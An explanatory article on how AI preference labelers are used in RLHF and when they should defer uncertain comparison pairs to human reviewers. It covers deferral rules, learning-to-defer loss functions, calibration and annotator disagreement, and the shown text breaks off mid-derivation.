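# When AI preference labelers should defer to humans, and whether deferral stays calibrated

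## How AI preference labels are made and where humans come in

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Their developers then adjust the models with preference labels. A preference label is a judgment about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers also use these labels to compare finished models.

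Preference labels usually came from paid human annotators, but language models now produce many of these labels. A model that labels or rates responses in place of a person is an AI labeler, though much of the literature calls it an LLM judge. Some developers and researchers keep people involved through deferral, in which the AI labeler handles the cases where it is confident and the rest go to a human.

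### From one label to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains that after its first round of training, a model tends to reproduce whatever its data contained, including harmful and biased text. The main remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with ordinary choices, such as which of two advertisements for a new sourdough business is better, an example from *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024).

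If a chatbot writes two advertisements in answer to one prompt and an annotator picks the second, that choice is one preference label. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a comparison yields about one bit of information, however much thought went into it. The label therefore leaves out the annotator's reasons. If several annotators judged the same pair, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.

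The developer gathers thousands of such labels and trains a reward model on them. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. A common way to train it is to turn its scores for the two responses, r₁ and r₂, into a probability that the first response is better:

p = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Training then adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible over the whole collection. After training, the model can score text that no annotator has read, such as an advertisement for a shoe shop.

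In the last stage, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The annotator's choice about sourdough, like the annotator's mistakes, reaches the chatbot only through the reward model. If annotators often pick the longer response because it is more informative, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, which Shah and colleagues list among the documented biases. Direct preference optimization, the best known of the methods that skip the reward model, trains the chatbot directly on the labels and depends on them just as much.

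### Why developers turned to AI labelers

Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, and their quality varies a great deal, as Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the paper *Hybrid Preferences*, note. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried AI feedback in 2022 by training a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. That work left open how the two kinds of label compare. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran the comparison at Google, and their procedure is still a good guide to how an AI label comes about. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

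The researchers used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model, as their AI labeler, with no special training for the job. The prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then a text with two candidate responses, and ended with the words "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word and rescaled them to add up to one, for example 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second.

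PaLM 2 sometimes favored a response because of its position in the prompt, and the smaller versions did so more. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. They also found that asking the model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict consistently brought its labels closer to human ones.

The reward model was trained directly on these graded labels. By the formula above, a label of 0.6 fits best when the reward model scores the two responses about 0.4 apart, and a label of 0.99 fits best when the gap is about 4.6. A label near 0.5 therefore trains the reward model to separate the two scores less than a label near 0 or 1 does.

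Lee and colleagues then trained one model on AI labels and another on human labels, and asked human evaluators to compare each with a baseline trained without preference labels. In summarizing Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the baseline 71% of the time and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators preferred the two models about equally when comparing them directly. In a test of harmlessness, evaluators judged 88% of responses from the model trained on AI labels harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. The researchers estimated that AI labeling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

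That is a strong case for AI labels on cost and speed. It is weaker on whether individual labels are right, because a reward model averages over thousands of them and can turn out well even if many are wrong. An AI labeler doesn't get tired and applies the same instructions to every pair, but its errors can also be consistent, as when it always leans toward the first response.

Lee and colleagues found that adding AI labels to human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone, although they thought other ways of combining them might. They used every AI label in training, including those barely above 0.5, and deferred none to humans.

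### What AI labelers do now

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. The AI labeler graded each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the researchers averaged the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the labeler gave each one. This worked at least as well as training with a reward model. Leading developers now use this kind of grading as part of training their models, usually with a written list of criteria called a rubric.

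According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the reward for training Gemini came from a reward model trained on human preference labels and from a "Critic", a language model prompted to grade responses by rubric. Google also uses AI labelers in safety testing, where some Gemini models try to provoke bad responses from the model under test and other Gemini models score the results. This yields thousands of useful examples an hour for each area tested, which would take a very large human staff to label.

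The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further by training without a conventional reward model on tasks that have no simple automatic check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a network that both writes the responses and grades them by rubric, and training improves both skills together. People contribute what the developers call "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

Anthropic works from a document of principles it calls a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). Claude uses the constitution to generate training data for later versions of itself, including rankings of possible responses, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*. Anthropic also still engages human workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its *System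 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, and its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

People and AI labelers already share the work at these companies, mostly by stage or by type of task. Some open research also divides the labeling of preference pairs between people and models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people label a "gold" collection. For each new pair, the system finds similar gold pairs and shows them as examples to a group of language models, which vote on its label for a second, "silver" collection.

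### Averaging, assistance and routing

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes several ways of combining human and AI judgment on individual cases. In averaging, a person and an AI labeler both judge every case and the developer merges the verdicts. In assistance, a person judges every case with help from an AI, which might point out flaws in a response or look up evidence. In routing, each case goes either to the AI labeler or to a person.

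Averaging and assistance may improve the labels, but only routing reduces the number of cases people have to read, which makes it appealing when there are a million pairs to label. The discussion below focuses on routing. It also covers assistance when a routed case reaches the reviewer with the AI's verdict or evidence attached, because people tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it (automation bias).

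Jain and colleagues tested routing on fact-checking, where a right answer is easier to establish than in matters of preference. They used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, which careful raters had already marked accurate or inaccurate. Their AI labeler searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. The most common verdict became the sentence's label, and the share of runs that gave that verdict became the labeler's confidence. The AI labeler was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority vote of five or six ordinary human raters was right on 80.6%.

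People were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident, even though those totals seem to give no reason to ask them. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The overall gain was only about 1.6 points because the improvement of about 11 points applied to just 15% of the sentences. That gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers picked 0.62 as one of the cut-offs that did best on the same data. However, deferring at a range of other cut-offs below 0.74 was also more accurate than using the AI alone.

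Miranda and colleagues built a router that sends each preference pair to either a human annotator or a language model, and they report that this improved annotation quality.

### Accepted labels and deferred cases

An AI label's confidence is a number meant to express how likely the label is to be right. It could be the larger of the two probabilities in Lee and colleagues' method, or the agreement between repeated runs. The threshold is the confidence above which the developer accepts the AI label without human review.

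Suppose an AI labeler judges a million pairs of responses, and 900,000 of its labels score above a threshold of 0.8. These accepted labels go into the training data unchanged. People label the other 100,000 pairs, which are the deferred cases. Coverage, the share of cases on which the AI label stands, is 90%.

People easily confuse coverage with the threshold. The developer chooses the threshold, and coverage then depends on how confident the AI labeler is on this particular set of pairs. A higher threshold means lower coverage and more work for people. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters rated about 25 sentences an hour. If preference pairs took as long, one human verdict on each deferred pair would take about 4,000 hours, compared with 40,000 for the full million.

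The saving comes with the risk of accepting wrong labels. If 95% of the accepted labels are right, 45,000 wrong ones enter the training data unnoticed, because people see only the deferred cases. Even the 95% is a guess until somebody checks the accepted labels. Confidence can replace that check only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels given at 90% confidence are right.

### Deferral to a person and escalation to a stronger model

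Many published systems that look like deferral involve no human reviewer. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a fast reward model scores most responses, and the system escalates uncertain cases to a stronger language model that needs much more compute. People supplied the labels used to train the reward model, but they don't review the uncertain cases.

Shah and colleagues argue that human oversight is too expensive to apply to everything a powerful model does, so cheaper AI judges have to stand in for it. These judges should seek further guidance from a person or a better model when they are unsure. Shah and colleagues also suggest cascades, in which cheap filters pass difficult cases to progressively more precise systems.

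Escalating to another model is practical during a training run because the model can answer quickly, while waiting for a person would usually delay training. Deferring to people is easier when a developer is assembling a set of labels in advance.

A stronger model and a human reviewer aren't interchangeable, however. Jain and colleagues attribute part of their gain to human accuracy falling less than AI accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure. A stronger language model may well find the same cases hard for the same reasons. Also, if a preference label is supposed to record what people prefer, then people are, as Jain and colleagues put it, "definitionally more accurate" than any AI, and a stronger model can only predict their preferences better. An experiment in which escalation to a stronger model saves money or improves scores is therefore weak evidence about human review. A developer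 can use both, sending a case to a stronger model first and to a person only if doubt remains.

Developers need to know when it is better to hand a case to a person, given that people are slow, costly and sometimes wrong. After finding a confidence threshold that works on one set of pairs, they also need to know whether the same confidence still corresponds to the same accuracy when the prompts, the responses or the AI labeler change.

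## When handing a case to a human is the right decision

When an AI labeler isn't sure which of two responses is better, whether it should ask a paid human reviewer depends on how well the reviewer would judge that particular pair compared with the AI. The reviewer may find the pair just as hard, or harder, and the review costs money either way.

### The rule

A developer can use three numbers to decide whether to send a pair to a human. Two of them depend on x, which is everything the developer knows about the pair before a review (the prompt, the two responses and the AI's confidence). Among pairs that look like x, p(x) is the chance that the AI label is right, and h(x) is the chance that a human label would be right. The third number, c, is the cost of a review, measured in wrong labels. If a wrong label does five dollars' worth of damage and a review costs 25 cents, c is 0.05.

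Accepting the AI label costs 1 − p(x) wrong labels on average. Deferring costs 1 − h(x), plus c for the review. So deferring is cheaper when

1 − h(x) + c < 1 − p(x)

which rearranges to

h(x) − c > p(x)

The developer should defer to the reviewer when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of asking. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that no other rule does better. They were writing about passing cases from a smaller model to a larger one, but the proof uses only the two chances of being right and the cost, so it also applies to human reviewers.

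An AI label might have a 0.60 chance of being right on a pair where a human label has a 0.55 chance, perhaps because the responses concern a technical subject that the reviewers don't know. Deferring on a hundred such pairs would add about five wrong labels. The developer should keep the AI's label, even if human reviews are free.

Suppose the AI has a 0.90 chance of labeling a pair correctly and the reviewer has a 0.98 chance, perhaps because the better response depends on slang the reviewers grew up with. Deferring on such pairs prevents about eight wrong labels per hundred. That is worthwhile if a review costs 0.05 times as much as a wrong label, but not if it costs 0.10 times as much.

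No confidence threshold can produce both of these decisions, because any threshold low enough to accept the technical pair's label at 0.60 also accepts the slang pair's at 0.90. A threshold of 0.8 gets both pairs wrong. In Jitkrittum and colleagues' analysis, the loss from each mistake is the gap between the two sides of the inequality. With c at 0.05, sending the technical pair to a person adds the equivalent of 0.10 wrong labels, and accepting the AI's label on the slang pair adds 0.03. Routing mistakes near the break-even point do little harm, so rough estimates of h(x) can still be useful.

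Few developers can put a number on the harm from a wrong label. More often, they have a fixed number of reviewers, with time for perhaps 100,000 pairs out of a million. They should then rank all the pairs by the human advantage, h(x) − p(x), and send reviewers the top 100,000, or fewer if the advantage reaches zero sooner. The advantage of the last pair sent serves as c. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, every cap on the deferral rate corresponds to some value of c.

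### When a confidence threshold is enough

Most systems use a threshold anyway, which is exactly right if people are equally accurate on every pair. In that case, h(x) is a constant h, and the rule becomes "defer when p(x) is below h − c". With human accuracy of 0.85 and a cost of 0.05, the threshold is 0.80.

This is a version of Chow's rule. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Each rejection carried a fixed penalty, and the best policy was to reject whenever the expected penalty for an error was higher. Chow's model doesn't include a human, so to get the threshold above, the developer sets the rejection penalty to 1 − h + c, which accounts for the reviewer's mistakes.

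*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with an even earlier result, from 1957, that covers both a fixed penalty for each rejection and a cap on the number of rejections. For problems with two possible answers, the 2019 paper assumes that the penalty for a rejection is less than half the penalty for an error. This makes sense for preference pairs because picking the likelier response is right at least half the time, so a reviewer for whom h − c is below 0.5 is never worth asking.

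Selective classification is a related method that doesn't require the developer to set a penalty for rejecting a case. One version fixes the coverage, which is the share of cases where the AI's label is accepted, and maximizes the accuracy of those labels. Another fixes an acceptable error rate among the accepted labels, say 5%, and maximizes coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents that approach as a way to avoid setting a rejection penalty, which is difficult. It suits a developer who wants a set of accepted labels with few errors. But it doesn't measure what happens to the rejected cases, and if the reviewers label them less accurately than the AI would have, the data set as a whole gets worse even though the accepted labels meet their target.

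People are not equally accurate on every pair, but Jitkrittum and colleagues identify a weaker condition under which a threshold can still work. It is enough that sorting the cases by the AI's chance of being right gives the same order as sorting them by the AI's advantage over the reviewer. Human accuracy may fall on hard cases, as long as it falls more slowly than the AI's. For example, if people lose half a point of accuracy for every point the AI loses, the two orders agree and some threshold is optimal.

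The AI labeler's confidence alone is a poor basis for deferral when the reviewers are specialists. For example, a labeler might be unsure about both cooking advice and organic chemistry, while its reviewers are excellent on cooking and no better than chance on chemistry. If it defers whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, it sends them both kinds of pair, and the chemistry reviews add cost and wrong labels.

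A threshold also wastes money when the correct labels are close to random, because the AI's confidence is rightly low and the cases go to people, who do no better. Jitkrittum and colleagues found a third problem, distribution shift, in which a given confidence score no longer indicates the same chance of being right as it did on the cases used to set the threshold.

Their remedy for all three is a small additional model that predicts the difference in accuracy directly. To apply one version of this to people, the developer would collect a sample of cases with a trusted label, an AI label and a human label. Each case would get a score of 1 if only the human was right, −1 if only the AI was right, and 0 otherwise. The additional model would learn to predict this score from the case, and the developer would defer when the prediction is above c. The AI labeler needs no retraining, which matters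 if it is a large commercial model that the developer can't modify.

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to preference pairs, but only to choose among reward models. Its router learns from pairs with known labels, especially those on which two reward models disagree, to predict which model is most likely to pick the preferred response. In medicine, the deferral system CoDoC uses past cases to estimate when a clinician does better than the AI.

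### Training a model to defer

Learning to defer methods use examples of past human decisions to learn when to ask a human. Much of the later work builds on *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). The "expert" in this literature is whoever receives the deferred cases, skilled or not. The paper's method needs training examples that each include the case x, the right label y, and the label m that the human gave.

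An ordinary classifier for preference pairs outputs two scores, one for "the first response is better" and one for "the second response is better". Mozannar and Sontag add a third score for "defer". The classifier picks the option with the highest score, and if that option is "defer", a human labels the pair.

The developer wants to minimize the error rate of the final labels. The final label is the human's if the model defers and the AI's otherwise. This error rate is hard to minimize directly because each label is either right or wrong, so a small change in the model's scores usually leaves the error rate unchanged, and training has no gradient to follow. Researchers therefore minimize a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss.

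To compute it, the model first turns its scores g₁, g₂ and g_defer into positive shares that add up to one. This is the softmax function, the same operation that turns a reward model's two scores into a probability:

s_k = e^g_k / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + e^g_defer)

The loss on one training example is then

L = −log s_y − [m = y] · log s_defer

where s_y is the share of the right label, and [m = y] is 1 if the human was right and 0 if not. The −log s_y term gets smaller as the model gives more weight to the right label. The term with s_defer gets smaller as the model gives more weight to deferring, and it counts only on examples where the human was right.

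It isn't obvious that this leads to the right rule, but the proof is short. Consider all the cases that look like x. Let η₁ and η₂ be the chances that the first and the second label are right, and h the chance that the human is right. The average loss over these cases is

−η₁ log s₁ − η₂ log s₂ − h log s_defer

The three weights add up to 1 + h, and a sum of this form is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight. So the best shares are η₁/(1 + h), η₂/(1 + h) and h/(1 + h). The denominators are equal, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when h is larger than both η₁ and η₂, which is the rule from the beginning with c set to zero.

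On the technical pair, the AI has a 0.60 chance of being right and the human 0.55. The shares are 0.39 for the AI's choice, 0.26 for the other response and 0.35 for deferring, so the model labels the pair itself. On the slang pair, the shares are 0.45 for the AI's choice and 0.49 for deferring, so the model defers. Mozannar and Sontag note that a cost for asking the human is easy to add.

A surrogate loss with this property is called consistent, meaning that minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing the actual number of errors. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. These conditions never hold in practice, so consistency rules out losses that are wrong in principle but is little help in predicting how well a particular model will do.

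The obvious alternative is to train the AI labeler by itself, train another model to predict when the human is right, and compare the two. This approach is also consistent, but Mozannar and Sontag object that the labeler then uses capacity on cases the human will handle anyway. A labeler with limited capacity would do better to concentrate on the cases where people are weak.

Their experiments support this, but less clearly than the theory suggests. In a simulation with two groups of cases and a simple linear model, their method beat the alternative of comparing two separate models by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only with a modified loss that ignored the right label wherever the human was correct. The consistent loss only matched the alternative. Joint training helped more clearly when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, accuracy was 70.1% with joint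 training and 62.3% without it.

The two approaches performed about equally well on 24,783 tweets that the model had to sort into hate speech, offensive language or neither. Mozannar and Sontag also compared how often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English with how often it wrongly flagged other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated human, but 0.449 when the system chose between the two by comparing confidence. A deferral rule that minimizes total errors can concentrate those errors on one group, even when the people it defers to treat the groups almost equally.

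### Estimating how good the human is

If deferral is free, the model only has to rank its scores correctly to decide whether to keep a case or defer it. Once deferral has a cost, the developer needs the actual values of h(x) and p(x), because the gap between them determines whether a review is worthwhile. With p(x) at 0.90, an h(x) of 0.98 may justify a review when an h(x) of 0.91 does not.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the softmax version is bad at supplying h(x). At the optimum, the share for deferring is h/(1 + h). Solving for h gives

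h = s_defer / (1 − s_defer)

which is a sensible probability only while s_defer is at most one half. Nothing in training keeps it there. If the share rises to 0.6, the estimated chance that the human is right is 1.5.

One test used images and a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five kinds of object and 20% of the time on five others. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even with those values capped at 1, the estimates missed the expert's real accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average.

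Part of the trouble is that the correct share for deferring is only 1/2 even when the human is always right. If the AI is guessing between two labels, each label gets 1/4. A model that puts 0.98 on deferring makes the same decision and seems to describe the situation better, but its estimate of h, the probability that the human is right, is 49 instead of 1.

Verma and Nalisnick's solution was to ask three separate yes-or-no questions, an approach known as one-versus-all. Is the first response better? Is the second? Would the human be right? With φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), the standard loss for yes-or-no questions, the loss becomes

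L = φ(g_y) + φ(−g_other) + [m = y] · φ(g_defer) + [m ≠ y] · φ(−g_defer)

where g_other is the score of the wrong label. The estimate of h now comes from the deferral score alone:

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−g_defer))

This always lies between 0 and 1. In the image test it lowered the average error to 3.0 points with no loss of accuracy. Verma and Nalisnick proved that the new loss is also consistent. The drawback is that the probabilities for the two labels no longer have to add up to one.

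The difference matters more when the developer can choose among several reviewers, such as a crowd worker, a nurse and a lawyer. To extend the rule, the developer estimates h for each reviewer, subtracts that reviewer's fee, and gives the case to whoever has the highest result, or keeps the AI label if that is higher. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes such a fee for every expert.

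Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, showed that in the softmax version a bad estimate for one reviewer spoils the estimates for the others. The formula for reviewer j is

h_j = s_j / (1 − the sum of all the deferral shares)

and the sum in the denominator includes everybody. Suppose a nurse is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of pair and a lawyer 60%. The correct deferral shares are 0.333 and 0.25, and the formula recovers 0.80 and 0.60. If the model overestimates only the lawyer's share, at 0.35, the lawyer's estimate jumps to 1.11. The nurse's estimate also rises, from 0.80 to 1.05, although the model had the nurse's share exactly right. In the one-versus-all version each reviewer has a separate score and a separate formula, so a mistake about the lawyer stays with the lawyer. Verma and colleagues did find trade-offs between the two versions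 in practice.

Researchers disagree about what causes the impossible probabilities. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced them to a loss that treats labels and deferral symmetrically, and built an asymmetric softmax loss that avoids them. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, argue that labels and reviewers should never have competed within one set of scores, and that each repair so far has left some other problem in training.

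In the original softmax loss, every reviewer who gets a case right adds another term. If six of eight reviewers are right, that case counts seven times as much in training as it would in an ordinary classifier. Cases that nearly everyone gets right are mostly easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice of reviewer hardly matters. A later fix rewards only one correct reviewer per case, but it also lowers the scores of the other correct reviewers, so the system can stop choosing a rare specialist.

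Montreuil and colleagues use a softmax for the labels and an independent yes-or-no output for each reviewer. In their comparison, only this method improved on the classifier alone in all three real data sets, none of which contains preference labels.

### What changes when the model is limited

Consistency assumes a model that can represent any function. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) examines models that can't. It constructs data on which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule together make no mistakes. Training with the earlier losses, including the consistent ones, did not find that solution.

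The reason is visible in the original formula. Suppose the human is right about a case and the model defers it with a share of 0.98, leaving 0.01 for the right label. The final label will be correct. But the loss is 4.6, nearly all of it from the −log s_y term, because the model has failed to learn a label that it doesn't need. A limited model then gives up accuracy elsewhere in order to fit cases that people already handle well. Mozannar and colleagues moved the two shares inside one logarithm:

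L = −2 log(s_y + [m = y] · s_defer)

On the same case, this loss is only 0.02, because either way of getting the right answer is enough. If the model class contains a solution with no errors, minimizing the new loss provably finds one. This property, called realizable consistency, holds for linear models and many neural networks.

The proof concerns the minimum of the loss and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Mozannar and colleagues also proved that, even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one that does much better than a coin toss, barring a very surprising result in complexity theory. In a simulation where the lowest possible error was 7.5%, a slow exact method reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the best earlier loss 21.4%. On real data sets, the new loss was competitive with the best earlier method but not dramatically better.

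They couldn't establish whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, and described a wider family of losses, some of which keep both guarantees when reviews have a cost. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the results to several experts and to cases where the predictor already exists and only the router needs training. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes that extension as the most general analysis of its kind so far.

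Most AI labelers fit the case where the predictor is already finished, because a developer who uses a large language model as the labeler will rarely retrain it to compensate for the weaknesses of a group of reviewers. Without that retraining, the developer loses the main benefit of joint training and still has to predict whether the model or a human reviewer is more likely to be right.

### What the rule takes for granted

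All of these methods need a right answer y for every training example, separate from the human label m. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, where y might be the consensus of three or more radiologists and m the reading of a radiologist outside that group. A developer could treat preference labels the same way, with a panel's majority as y and one reviewer's verdict as m. If the developer instead defines the right answer as whatever the reviewer says, h(x) is 1 for every pair. The rule then sends reviewers every case where the AI's chance of error is greater than c, and nobody can measure how accurate the reviewers are.

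Training also needs human labels on some cases that the AI would have kept, so the developer has to pay for some reviews that look unnecessary. A developer who collects reviews only on low-confidence pairs learns nothing about h(x) at high confidence and can't discover a case like the slang pair.

Another assumption is that human skill stays constant. Mozannar and colleagues model the reviewer as a fixed function that always gives the same label for the same information, but real reviewers change. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, after practice. A router that had learned h(x) from the first round would have deferred too little in the later one.

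Finally, the methods assume that future cases resemble past ones. A new kind of prompt can change both p(x) and h(x), possibly by different amounts or in different directions.

### The rule in the fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues' experiment with unassisted raters is a good test of the simple version of the rule, because people rated all 1,918 sentences, including those on which the AI was confident. That makes it possible to see what people would have done with every case. (The same paper also tests several forms of AI assistance.)

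Sending people the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where they beat it by 71.3% to 60.5%, raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. That gain is their 10.8-point advantage multiplied by the share of sentences deferred:

280 / 1,918 × 10.8 = 1.6 points

The improvement came entirely from choosing which sentences to send to people. People were 7.1 points less accurate than the AI over the whole set, so sending them 280 sentences at random would have lowered accuracy by about one point.

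The same figures show why a plain threshold was good enough here. On the 1,638 sentences above the threshold, the AI must have been right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. On the uncertain sentences, the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower, while the human majority's was only about 11 points lower. Human accuracy was far from constant, but it fell much less than the AI's, as Jitkrittum and colleagues' condition requires.

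Setting a higher threshold to be safe would have been a mistake. Routing beat the AI alone only at thresholds below about 0.74. A threshold of 0.75 would have sent 611 sentences to people, including 331 that the lower threshold left to the AI. The AI was still fairly unsure about those 331, but people must have been less accurate on them overall, because adding them erased the gain. A developer who sent all 611 to people would have paid for more than twice as many reviews, with little or no improvement over the AI alone.

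Deferral also takes paid human time. At about 25 ratings an hour and an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, each deferred sentence took about 13 minutes. The 280 sentences took around 61 hours and yielded about 30 more correct labels, or about two hours of work per extra correct label. That could be well worth it for a safety test or a set of reference labels, but it's hard to justify for one preference label among a million.

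The developer can reduce the time spent per extra correct label by using fewer raters. Individual raters in a later unassisted group averaged 67.3% on the same 280 sentences, still 6.8 points better than the AI. At the speeds recorded in the two rounds, a single rating per sentence would have taken between 35 minutes and an hour of rater time for each extra correct label. Both h(x) and c depend on how many people look at a case, and the first person adds the most accuracy for the time spent.

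In the later round with practiced raters, the same threshold of 0.62 gave 90.3%, so the original gain is less likely to have come from a lucky set of human ratings. But the later round used the same sentences and AI labels, so it can't show how a threshold chosen on those sentences would perform on new material.

The experiment also leaves most of the theory in this area untested. The router used only the AI's confidence and did not predict which sentences suited the raters. About 125 of the roughly 205 errors that remained after routing were among the accepted labels, and a better router might have deferred some of those cases.

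The larger gap is between facts and preferences. Jain and colleagues could calculate human accuracy because each sentence had a reference label, the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. They also dropped every sentence that any of the three thought didn't need assessment. A comparison between two advertisements for a sourdough business has no such label. Before a developer can measure how often reviewers are right, somebody has to decide whose preference counts as the right answer.

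## What counts as a correct label when people disagree

The deferral rule needs a correct answer, and for preference labels developers usually use the majority vote of a few annotators. This is a sensible substitute if annotators mostly agree and the few who dissent have made mistakes. In recent preference data, however, people disagree a lot, and mistakes explain only a small part of the disagreement.

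### How often people agree

In *GDPval* (2025), professionals comparing work from their own occupation agreed with each other 71% of the time, although they spent more than an hour on each comparison on average. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on ordinary chatbot responses, against a reference range of 60% to 75%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

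MultiPref, the collection of 10,461 comparisons that Miranda and colleagues built, has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts for every pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha then kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. Even there, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. (In the remaining cases, one group called a tie.)

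Both groups still ranked the six models that wrote the responses in the same order, because the differences mostly canceled out in the averages. An AI labeler decides whether to defer on one pair at a time, so averaging can't cancel out the differences there.

Some published data sets appear to have much higher agreement. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), similar filtering raised the kappa for helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706. Filtering removes careless work, but it also removes pairs on which careful people disagree. A developer who tests an AI labeler only on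 the remaining pairs will learn little about how it handles divided opinion.

### Why people disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where everyone's preference was slight. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

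The most common cause of disagreement was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and people differ on which they would rather read. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements. One such prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and one response introduced itself as a database while the other displayed a command prompt. Errors in the responses appeared in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and some annotators may have missed them or cared less about them.

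In the same study, whether people disagreed had little effect on how often the AI labeler chose a winner. On MultiPref, it chose one for 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it did so somewhat less often for divided pairs, at 57.3% against 64.6%. An ordinary reward model, trained on majority labels, did no better. Given one divided and one agreed pair from MultiPref, it gave the divided pair the smaller score gap only 46% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average, it identified the divided pair about 62% of the time.

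### Two pairs at 50/50

Suppose an AI labeler compares two pairs of responses and, in each pair, gives both responses a 50% chance of being preferred. One is the necklace pair, where the AI has good grounds for thinking that people are evenly split. The other is about organic chemistry. Any chemist would pick the same response, but the AI doesn't know which one.

A confidence threshold sends both of these pairs to a human. One label from a chemist is enough to settle the chemistry pair, but another label on the necklace pair only records another person's taste, and the next reviewer is as likely as not to disagree.

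The doubt about the necklaces comes from real disagreement among people, and more labels do not reduce it. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The doubt about the chemistry is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the AI's ignorance and shrinks with more labels.

Entropy puts numbers on both. If a person prefers the first response with probability q, the entropy of that person's label, in bits, is

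H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 bit at 50/50 and zero when the answer is certain. Let p be the actual share of people who prefer the first response. The AI doesn't know p, but it considers some values more likely than others, and their average, m, is its prediction for the next label, y. Then

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

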